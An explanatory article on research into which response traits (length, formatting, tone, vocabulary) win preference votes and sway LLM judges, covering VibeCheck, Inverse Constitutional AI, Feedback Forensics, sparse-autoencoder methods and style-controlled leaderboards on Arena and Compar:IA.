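| News summaries | Command X, TNLG v2 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

For mathematics and summaries, the researchers picked models that ranked close together on HELM but that the LLM judges rated very differently. The win rates are therefore examples of how large the gap in the judges' ratings can be, and it may be much smaller for other pairs of models with similar HELM scores.

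The mathematics experiment used problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and included only those that both models had answered correctly. The judges nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's response in 76% of cases.

The models' responses to one simple problem, finding the difference between 2(6) + 4(3) and 8(3 + 3), show how they differed. GPT-4o wrote a short introduction and set out each calculation in symbols. Llama used headed steps, mentioned the order of operations in each one and spelled out every multiplication in words. Across the dataset, a formal tone and more notation were associated with winning, while overexplaining was associated with losing. Llama's heavy structure also counted against it, although formatting had been associated with winning on Arena.

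This is good evidence that two correct responses can differ in their appeal, at least to an LLM judge, but weaker evidence of how strong the preference is. GPT-4o was one of the two judges, and LLM judges sometimes favour their own outputs. Responses with correct final answers can also differ in the quality of their reasoning, so the judges may have been responding to more than style.

The experiment shows even less about which traits were responsible. The preference predictions were 72.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 76% for always choosing GPT-4o. The traits identified which model wrote each response in 97.1% of pairs, so a regression that used them only to recognise GPT-4o would score about 74%. Any other habit of GPT-4o, including one that nobody listed, could explain the preference equally well.

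The captions pass this test, because the traits predicted preference with 89.0% accuracy, while always choosing GPT-4V would have been right 80% of the time. GPT-4V wrote poetically and inferred the feelings and personalities of the people in the picture, while Gemini described what was visible. However, the researchers compared the captions without the images to save money. A judge that cannot see the image may reward vivid detail without being able to check whether it is true.

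In the summary experiment, Command X wrote clearer introductions and conclusions, gave more specific examples, and conveyed more of a story's emotion, while TNLG v2 wrote choppy, factual sentences. Predictions based on these traits matched the judges' choices less often than always picking Command X would have. In one sample pair, Command X's fuller response broke an instruction by using four sentences when the prompt asked for three.

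### Comparison with traits that people found

Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier comparison of human and machine writing to check whether VibeCheck finds the differences that people notice. For that comparison, *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), Guo, Zhang and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from people and from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Volunteers each browsed at least 100 sets of answers and described the differences. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the resulting list of differences to 200 annotators, but Guo and colleagues report more than 200 pieces of feedback, which they combined with their own observations. Only 17 volunteers took part in their formal tests.

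Dunlap and colleagues matched VibeCheck's traits to eight of the ten differences on the human list. In both lists, ChatGPT's answers are longer, more formal, better organised and less emotional, while people's answers are more likely to cite sources. Some matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired VibeCheck's finding that ChatGPT urges users to seek professional help with the volunteers' finding that it shows less bias and harmful content. They also matched three of VibeCheck's ten traits to the same human observation, that ChatGPT gives longer and more detailed answers.

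VibeCheck missed the observations that ChatGPT makes up facts and that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question, while people wander off topic and respond to what the questioner really wants to know. It may have partly captured the second, because its full list includes a trait that ranges from strict focus on the topic to irrelevant context.

The first miss is more serious. An invented law can look just like a real one, so a model that compares two responses without checking their claims is unlikely to notice the difference. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both misses to GPT-4o, and a stronger model with access to a search engine might do better.

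### Traits that accompany accuracy

If VibeCheck misses differences in accuracy, they become a confounder, and its second regression can attribute their effect to style. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a model whose responses seem engaging because they are accurate and clear.

Suppose, for example, that voters in 100 battles care only about accuracy. In 60 of them, the two responses are equally accurate, and the friendlier one wins 30. In the other 40, only one response is right, and voters always choose it. If the friendlier response is right in 30 of those 40, it wins 60 of the 100 battles. Its odds of winning are then 1.5, and a regression on friendliness alone gives a weight of ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. Friendliness appears to raise the odds of winning by half, although it has no effect on any vote.

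Conversely, if the friendlier response is usually the less accurate one, a real preference for friendliness may not appear in the results.

Adding accuracy to the regression would remove the error in this example, but someone has to measure accuracy first, which is easy for questions with an answer key and difficult for most Arena prompts. Limiting the analysis to correct answers, as in the mathematics experiment, removes differences in accuracy but leaves other differences between the models. A more direct test would change one trait of a response without changing its content and see whether the votes change. Dunlap and colleagues leave interventions based on the traits to future work.

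### Judge errors and variation between runs

VibeCheck uses cheap models as judges because it needs so many judgements. Scoring ten traits on 839 battles, with two judges and two orders, takes 33,560 of them. Dunlap and colleagues report that these judges are often wrong. For example, one user asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered that it opens to the left and Llama said down, but GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's response more accurate. Another user asked whether a medical journal was fully open access. The right answer depended on when the question was asked, and the judges had different knowledge cutoffs.

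The kappa filter removes traits on which the two judges often disagree, but it cannot detect mistakes that they share. The threshold of 0.2 is also low. In the main Arena analysis, kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.64, and the lowest value was for the use of personal pronouns, which a short program could count without error. Random mistakes in the scores tend to make a trait's link with votes look weaker than it is. Systematic mistakes are worse. If a judge tends to call the better response the more engaging one, engagement will seem to win votes even if it doesn't.

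Running VibeCheck again can also produce different traits. Each round starts from only 20 battles, and GPT-4o may describe the same difference differently each time. The researchers do not report how much the lists vary. A trait that appears in several independent runs deserves more confidence than one that appears once.

### What later work took from VibeCheck

Later studies kept the steps that discover and check differences between models, but mostly left out predicting votes. Kempf and colleagues adapted the method to find unexpected changes in a model's behaviour. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare responses to 1,000 real user prompts and tested the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts. They found more tables in a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than in the stable version. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%.

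The same study shows a limit of any method that relies only on responses. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Their method did not find this assumption, because the assumption rarely affected responses to ordinary prompts. It did find side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed responses.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the LLM that proposes traits with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers pass every response through one "reader" model and count how often each feature appears in each model's responses. An LLM judge then checks the most promising differences, and the researchers accept any that exceeds one percentage point,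 so a rare trait is more likely to be accepted than under VibeCheck's threshold. Dunlap, who worked on both projects, reports that this approach found larger differences than LLM-based methods modelled on her earlier work, at between a half and an eighth of the cost.

Kempf and colleagues later found that an improved LLM-based version was about as accurate as the autoencoder method, and that its descriptions were easier to use. For example, the LLM described the Gemini preview as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that produce a table.

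## Which traits preference datasets reward

VibeCheck compares two models at a time, while other researchers look for traits that tend to win votes across a whole preference dataset, which can contain responses from dozens of models. Developers train reward models on such data, so language models trained with those reward models may pick up the same traits.

### Writing principles that reproduce the votes

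In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from existing votes on pairs of responses and searches for a short constitution that would lead a language model to cast the same votes. The best constitution of at most n principles is the one for which the model's votes match the originals on the highest percentage of pairs.

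The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses and the vote, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar wording.
3. The program keeps one principle, chosen at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It either picks a response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
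5. The program drops principles that do not help to reproduce the votes or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top n.

A language model told to pick the better response already agrees with most human votes, so a constitution can raise that agreement only a little. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every vote in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each judged by four people. Without a constitution, the model agreed with 34% of the reversed votes. With a constitution written from half of the pairs, it agreed with 61% of the reversed votes on the other half, which suggests that the principles conveyed much of the reversed preference but far from all of it.

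They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 votes. The principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of votes in Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from varied backgrounds discussed values and controversial topics with 21 models. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the votes it applied to in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM.

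A principle can match votes that people cast for other reasons. Presumably nobody set out to choose the overly long response, for example. Several different constitutions can also fit the same votes equally well. The risk of mistaking why people voted as they did is greater with little data. When the researchers tried to explain why people born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B, the resulting constitutions suggested that the reason was its conciseness, but they had only 30 pairs and none left over to test that explanation.

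### Scoring one trait at a time

*Feedback Forensics* reuses much of this procedure but scores each trait separately. For each of 40 traits, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selects the response in every pair that shows more of the trait. It can also select both or neither. The toolkit then compares these selections with the human votes.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge selects one response for a trait. The toolkit also calculates Cohen's kappa between those selections and the votes, with chance agreement fixed at 0.5 because the judge sees the responses in random order. The main result combines the two measures:

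strength = kappa × relevance

Suppose 1,000 battles each produce a winner. The judge finds one response more structured than the other in 700 of them, and the more structured response wins 434 of those.

- Relevance is 700/1,000 = 0.7.
- Agreement is 434/700 = 0.62.
- Kappa is (0.62 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.24.
- Strength is 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The more structured response won 434 battles and lost 266, and (434 − 266)/1,000 also gives 0.168. So when there are no ties, strength is the trait's wins minus its losses, divided by the total number of battles, and ranges from −1 to 1.

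Multiplying by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the results. In a sample of 10,000 Arena battles, the judge found one response more offensive than the other in only 70. The more offensive response usually won, giving a kappa of 0.74, but the trait's strength was 0.005.

### What won votes on Arena

The Arena sample contains English conversations from June to August 2024. The last column of the table, calculated as 50% plus half of kappa, is the share of votes that went to the response with more of the trait. It covers only battles where the judge found a difference and the voter chose a winner.

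| Trait | Relevance | Kappa | Strength | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 62% |
| More verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 58% |
| More factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 67.5% |
| More examples | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 62% |
| More confident | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 61.5% |
| More concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 40% |
| Refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 | 12.5% |

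Formatting and verbosity have the highest strengths, but voters did not necessarily care more about them than about accuracy. When the judge saw a difference in correctness, the more correct response won about two-thirds of the time, a higher win rate than that of the longer or more structured response. Correctness has a lower strength because the judge saw a difference in correctness in only 30% of battles.

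The result for verbosity is close to the 57.1% that Findeis and colleagues found on Arena with a different judge. Length also had the strongest association with people's ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), although the study's survey had no question about length.

Relevance, or whether a trait applies to a battle, is the less reliable part of the measurement. The judge saw a difference in verbosity in 96% of battles but a difference in conciseness in only 47%, although the two traits are near opposites. People also had trouble with relevance when two of the toolkit's authors labelled ten traits in 101 Arena battles. When both thought a trait applied, they usually agreed on which response had more of it (an average kappa of 0.60), but they agreed much less on whether it applied (0.34).

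Measured against the same labels, the judge was less reliable on correctness than on verbosity. It agreed with the researchers on which response was more verbose 95% of the time, but on which was more factually correct only 64% of the time. GPT-5 mini, run three times on each pair, reached 96% on correctness, but the researchers chose Gemini because it was cheaper.

If the judge is right 64% of the time, random errors could not have produced the Arena result. They would shrink kappa to 28% of its true value (2 × 0.64 − 1), so the observed 0.35 would require a true kappa of 1.25, above the maximum of 1. One explanation is that the 64% estimate, which probably rests on about 30 battles or fewer, is too low. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the true kappa would be a plausible 0.58. The other explanation is that the judge's errors favour the responses that voters liked, perhaps because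 the judge and the voters both mistake well-organised answers for correct ones, in which case part of the apparent reward for correctness would be a reward for presentation.

### Experts, non-experts and an AI annotator

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each with votes from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. All judged the same responses, so differences between their results cannot come from the prompts. The table gives the strengths that *Feedback Forensics* reports for the five traits on which these annotators differed most, with separate figures for each set of human votes.

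| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favoured the same traits. These preferences were generally weakest among experts and strongest in GPT-4 Turbo, but the differences were modest. The more verbose response won about 66% of expert votes and 69% of non-expert votes. For verbosity and conciseness, the difference between GPT-4 Turbo's preferences and those of non-experts was within the margin of error.

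*Feedback Forensics* suggests that non-experts and AI annotators follow simpler rules than experts do, and that a list of traits captures these rules well. Carelessness cannot explain the gap between experts and non-experts, because random votes would have pulled the non-experts' figures towards zero. Experts may give more weight to things the list measures poorly, such as errors that only a specialist would notice.

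### How PRISM votes differ in tone

PRISM voters also favoured longer, more confident and more factually correct responses. They differed from Arena voters mainly on tone. Formal language had a strength of 0.17 in PRISM and 0.03 on Arena, and politeness had strengths of 0.15 and 0.01. Ethical considerations helped in PRISM (0.13) and made no difference on Arena. Casual language had slight effects in opposite directions, negative in PRISM (−0.05) and positive on Arena (0.02).

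Differences in politeness were more common in PRISM, but that explains little of the gap, because the more polite response won about 63% of the time in PRISM and 50.5% on Arena. The subject matter may explain more, since people discussing abortion or religion may value courtesy more than people asking for code. PRISM and Arena also had different voters, and these figures cannot separate the effect of the voters from that of the subject matter.

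### Learning traits with a sparse autoencoder

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) describes a way to find traits without asking a language model to propose them. The method first converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a list of numbers that represents how the responses differ, but a person can't interpret those numbers by reading them.

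An autoencoder is a neural network trained to convert its input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the code must be zero for any given input. Movva and colleagues use 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for an average pair. The network can rebuild the differences well only if each feature represents something that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using emojis. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does.

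GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions do not significantly match the network's values. They use logistic regression to estimate how each remaining feature is related to the votes. Unlike in VibeCheck, each regression contains a single feature and the difference in word count, so a trait does not look popular merely because long responses tend to have it.

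The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They expected correctness to dominate votes on those questions and doubted that embeddings would capture it. Their results therefore cover preferences on more subjective prompts and do not show how voters weigh accuracy against style.

To check how much the features explain, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same votes. They used AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The gap was much smaller on Arena (0.700 against 0.716) and larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness (0.587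 against 0.789).

Some voters in another dataset, Community Alignment, explained their choices in writing. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method did not use the explanations, so this is good evidence that it finds differences that people notice.

On Arena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. The corresponding gap in *Feedback Forensics*, which does not hold length constant, is 24 points (62% against 38%). The samples differ, but the comparison suggests length explains only part of formatting's advantage.

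The largest effect was a drop of 31 points for refusing a request. In the clearest cases, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and voters chose the other model's unsafe response. The researchers reversed 1,000 of these votes and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Its performance on other questions did not measurably fall. Reversing the votes also changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. These adjusted ratings no longer measure what voters preferred, because the researchers replaced some votes with their own judgement about safety.

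The same trait can raise a response's predicted win rate in one dataset and lower it in another. Flippant jokes, for example, raised it on Arena and in a dataset of Reddit comments but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A developer who combines such datasets trains the reward model on conflicting preferences.

Datasets also differ in which preferences they can reveal, because a vote can reflect a preference for a trait only if the responses differ in that trait. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses meant to reflect different values, so they differed more in content.

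Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten traits per dataset from each method. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 features from their method significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broader, and none of those for Arena mentioned formatting or unsafe requests.

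### Overlapping traits and causes

*Feedback Forensics* calls a trait with positive strength "encouraged", but this means only that the trait is correlated with winning. Traits also overlap. In the Arena sample, the responses that the judge called more factually correct also tended to be longer, more structured and more confident, with more examples. *Feedback Forensics* compares each trait with the votes separately, so the same win can count towards all five traits, and adding their strengths would count it five times.

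Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that small classes mattered and alphabetical order did not. A standard preference model lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference as a possible reason. The researchers also had a language model name 15 dimensions on which chatbot responses differ, which together captured only 6% of the variation between responses. Similar lists captured 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. A short list of traits therefore leaves out many differences that could have affected the votes.

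Context can also change what a correlation means. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. About 75% of the voters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and received advice about renting clothes to protect the environment.

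A reward model trained on these votes might learn to penalise the subject even where it belongs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to check for this. The method groups responses by topic, measures whether voters favour or penalise a trait within each group, and keeps only patterns that have the same direction in both halves of the data. A developer can then see whether a preference is confined to contexts where it makes sense or appears throughout the dataset.

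### How models have moved relative to GPT-4o

*Feedback Forensics* also measures models' own traits. It replaces the human vote with a rule that always selects the model under study, so a positive strength means the model shows more of a trait than its opponent. The researchers gave ten models 500 Arena prompts and compared each response with GPT-4o's.

| Model | Bold and italics | Verbosity | Compliments the user's question |
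|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.43 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

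Claude models came to use more bold and italics, while Gemini models used them heavily throughout. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 Chat used far more bold and italics than GPT-4o and wrote longer responses, but GPT-5.1 Chat gave the less verbose response in at least 85% of comparisons. The newest model in each of the three families complimented the user's question about as often as GPT-4o did. Across all 40 traits, the average gap between a family's highest and lowest strength was 0.26 for OpenAI and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini.

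Arena voters in 2024 favoured longer and more formatted responses, but OpenAI's later models moved away from both traits. The traits that win votes are therefore poor predictors of what a developer will do next.

A Gemini model judged these comparisons, so the researchers repeated them with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Both judges found that the Gemini models used much more bold and italics than GPT-4o and that GPT-5.1 Chat used much less. They disagreed more about tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for politeness with the Gemini judge and −0.22 with the Claude judge. GPT-5.1 Chat scored 0.03 for casual language with the Gemini judge and 0.63 with the Claude judge.

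On average, each judge gave models from its own family only slightly higher strengths. On individual traits, however, changing the judge typically moved the gap between two families by about 0.1, and once by 0.54. The researchers cannot tell whether the judges favour their own families or interpret some traits differently. They recommend using a second judge from another family to check any difference between families on a single trait.

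## Adjusting rankings for length, formatting and sentiment

Longer and more heavily formatted responses tend to win votes, so these features alone may raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. Style control estimates how the models would rank if the two responses in every battle had the same length and formatting. Li and colleagues introduced it on Arena in August 2024, and Compar:IA and the data company Scale AI later added similar adjustments to their leaderboards.

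### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry regression

The plain Bradley–Terry model predicts a battle from the two models' scores alone. Style control adds the measured differences between the two responses:

ln(odds that A wins) = bA − bB + γ1z1 + … + γkzk

Here z1 might be the difference in length and z2 the difference in the number of headings. Each coefficient γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference is associated with winning. The data has a column for each style feature as well as the columns for the models, and the regression estimates the scores b and the coefficients γ together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by b alone. When two responses have the same length and formatting, every z is zero, so bA − bB is the log odds that A beats B.

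The analyst has to decide what counts as a large difference. Li and colleagues measure length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and divide the difference by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length gives 20/1,020 = 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60 = 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader is much more likely to notice it in the shorter pair. Li and colleagues treat headings, bold text and lists in the same way. They then standardise each feature, so that its coefficient refers to a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary.

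The idea came from length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues published earlier in 2024. AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled version fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then predicts how often the model would win if that difference were zero. It divides the difference in tokens by its standard deviation and applies a function that levels off, so a huge gap has little more effect than a large one. Unlike Arena's formula, it treats the two 20-token gaps above as equal.

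Dubois and colleagues could check their length adjustment against human votes on Arena. It raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the LLM judge had given length more weight than human voters did. Style control on Arena adjusts the human votes themselves, so there is no equally natural standard to check the result against.

### How two models can swap places

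Suppose models A and B meet in 400 battles, and A usually writes more. These results are invented.

| | Battles | Won by A | A's win odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is longer | 300 | 180 | 1.5 |
| B's response is longer | 100 | 30 | 0.43 |
| All battles | 400 | 210 | 1.11 |

A wins 52.5% of the battles, which puts it 17 points ahead on the 400-point scale. To keep the arithmetic simple, let z be 1 when A's response is longer and −1 when B's is. The regression then has to satisfy two equations:

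- bA − bB + γ = ln(1.5) = 0.41
- bA − bB − γ = ln(0.43) = −0.85

Adding the equations and halving the result gives bA − bB = −0.22. Subtracting them and halving gives γ = 0.63. B now leads by 38 points, and the model predicts that B would win about 55% of battles between responses of equal length.

The reversal follows from the original counts. A won 60% of the battles in which it wrote more, while B won 70% of those in which B wrote more. A came out ahead overall only because it wrote more three times as often as B did.

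The calculation works because the longer response did not always come from the same model. If A's response had been longer by the same amount in all 400 battles, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether people preferred A or preferred longer responses.

### What Arena found in 2024

The original post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the coefficients for three versions of the adjustment.

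| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the regression, a response longer by one standard deviation had 28% higher odds of winning, since exp(0.249) = 1.28. An increase of one standard deviation in lists raised the odds by 3%. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large. Long responses usually contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists also reflects the effect of length. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and markdown was secondary.

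The adjustment changed the ranks of several well-known models. Models share a rank when the votes cannot separate them.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell the furthest. Claude 3 Opus gained the most. The post also says that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but in its figures the model's rank is unchanged across all prompts and only one place higher on hard ones.

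A feature with a small coefficient can still change a particular model's rank substantially. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for markdown alone moved it to 8th. The size of the change depends on the coefficient and on how much the model differs from its opponents on that feature.

### Sentiment and emojis

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the response to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a friendly explanation of a plane crash could count as positive.

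In direct comparisons, Arena found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative responses did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that these were often replies to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted an insulting answer.

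These percentages do not account for which model wrote each response, so cheerful responses may have won partly because strong models wrote them. The regression controls for the model. After Arena added sentiment and emojis to the regression's existing style features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena also reports that a positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression contained only sentiment and emojis. This is weak evidence that tone matters separately from formatting. When formatting is left out of the regression, the estimated effect of tone can include the effect of any formatting that usually accompanies it, just as the estimated effect of lists included the effect of length.

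### What Arena's default ranking adjusts for

Arena had made the adjusted ranking its default for ordinary chat by August 2025. The clearest evidence is the 26 August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which records that Arena returned its leaderboard for search-based answers to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The changelog has no entry for the chat leaderboard's switch to the adjusted ranking. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena has logged every change of method since July 2025, so the switch probably came before then.

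The published method adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. Arena said in 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category, but no such change appears in the log up to late October 2026, so the default ranking probably does not adjust for tone or emojis. LMArena has released the ranking code, including the style adjustment, so anyone can change the set of features and refit the model.

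In May 2026 Arena added two variables to its regression, one for each of two voter tendencies unrelated to style. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and found that voters in these battles favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because nobody thinks that appearing on the left makes a response better, whereas a longer response may well be better.

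### Bold text and varied vocabulary on Compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues applied style control to 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA. They measured every response as it stood when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. Besides length and five kinds of formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

The simplest measure of variety in vocabulary divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The dog chased the other dog" has four different words out of six, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore preferred a moving average, which calculates the ratio in a sliding window of 50 tokens and averages the results. This average was almost unrelated to text length.

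The table shows the change in win odds for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature. Every regression also controls for the identity of the models, so a feature's estimated effect does not merely reflect strong models' tendency to use it.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
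| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column covers only 127,092 battles because some responses lacked the language measurements. On those same battles, adding length and language to the regression lowers the figure for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%, so the change of sample does not explain the drop. The apparent effect of lists almost disappears, and what remains is not statistically significant.

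Length seems less important here than on Arena, in large part because of the choice of features. When Zilinskas and colleagues added only length to the formatting features, length had the largest coefficient, as it did on Arena. That coefficient shrank after they added the language measures. One of these, the simple word ratio, falls as responses get longer, so it carries much of the same information as length. Length also matters more in short responses. A difference of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% in battles with shorter responses, but by only 6.3% in battles with longer responses.

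Vocabulary variety was the steadiest of the language measures. It remained positive when the researchers removed common function words (+11.7%), left out capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names (+13.3%) or used another formula (+12.7%). Voters may enjoy varied language. They could also, without noticing the variety, dislike repetition, which can lower the score, or value the specific terms a subject needs, which can raise it.

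Differences between models explain much of the pattern in the raw votes. When the regression left out the models' identities, longer sentences were associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning. Including them reduced the figure to 2.3%, which was not statistically significant. Popular models tend to write longer sentences, but sentence length is a poor predictor of which of a model's responses will win.

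Together, these features do not predict individual votes well. Predictions based on the models' identities and formatting are correct for 63.5% of votes, and adding length and language raises this to 64.2%. Even a weak association with votes, however, can reorder a leaderboard on which many models have nearly equal scores.

### Bold text in longer conversations

About 11% of the votes came after the user had sent two or more messages. In these conversations, bold text was much more weakly associated with winning. The figures below come from the regression that includes length and language.

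| Feature | One message | Two or more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

The drops for bold text and headings are statistically significant, while those for length and vocabulary are not. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings signal the important points to a reader. After several exchanges, the voter has seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so these signals may matter less.

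However, users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have harder tasks or may find the first two responses too similar to choose between. The way the study counts formatting could also contribute, because it adds up the bold phrases in all of a model's messages, and a lead of ten phrases is less noticeable across five messages than in one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the study adds up length in the same way and the figure for length fell much less. The subject of the conversation does not seem to explain the pattern either, since the pattern hardly changed when the researchers let the effect of formatting vary by topic.

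### How far models move

Compar:IA scores adjusted for formatting alone have a correlation of 0.985 with the original scores, but some models move many places. Mistral Large 2512 falls from third to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from ninth to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also covers length and language, 36 of the 116 models move by at least ten ranks. GPT-5.3 then gains 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses heavy formatting, loses 48.

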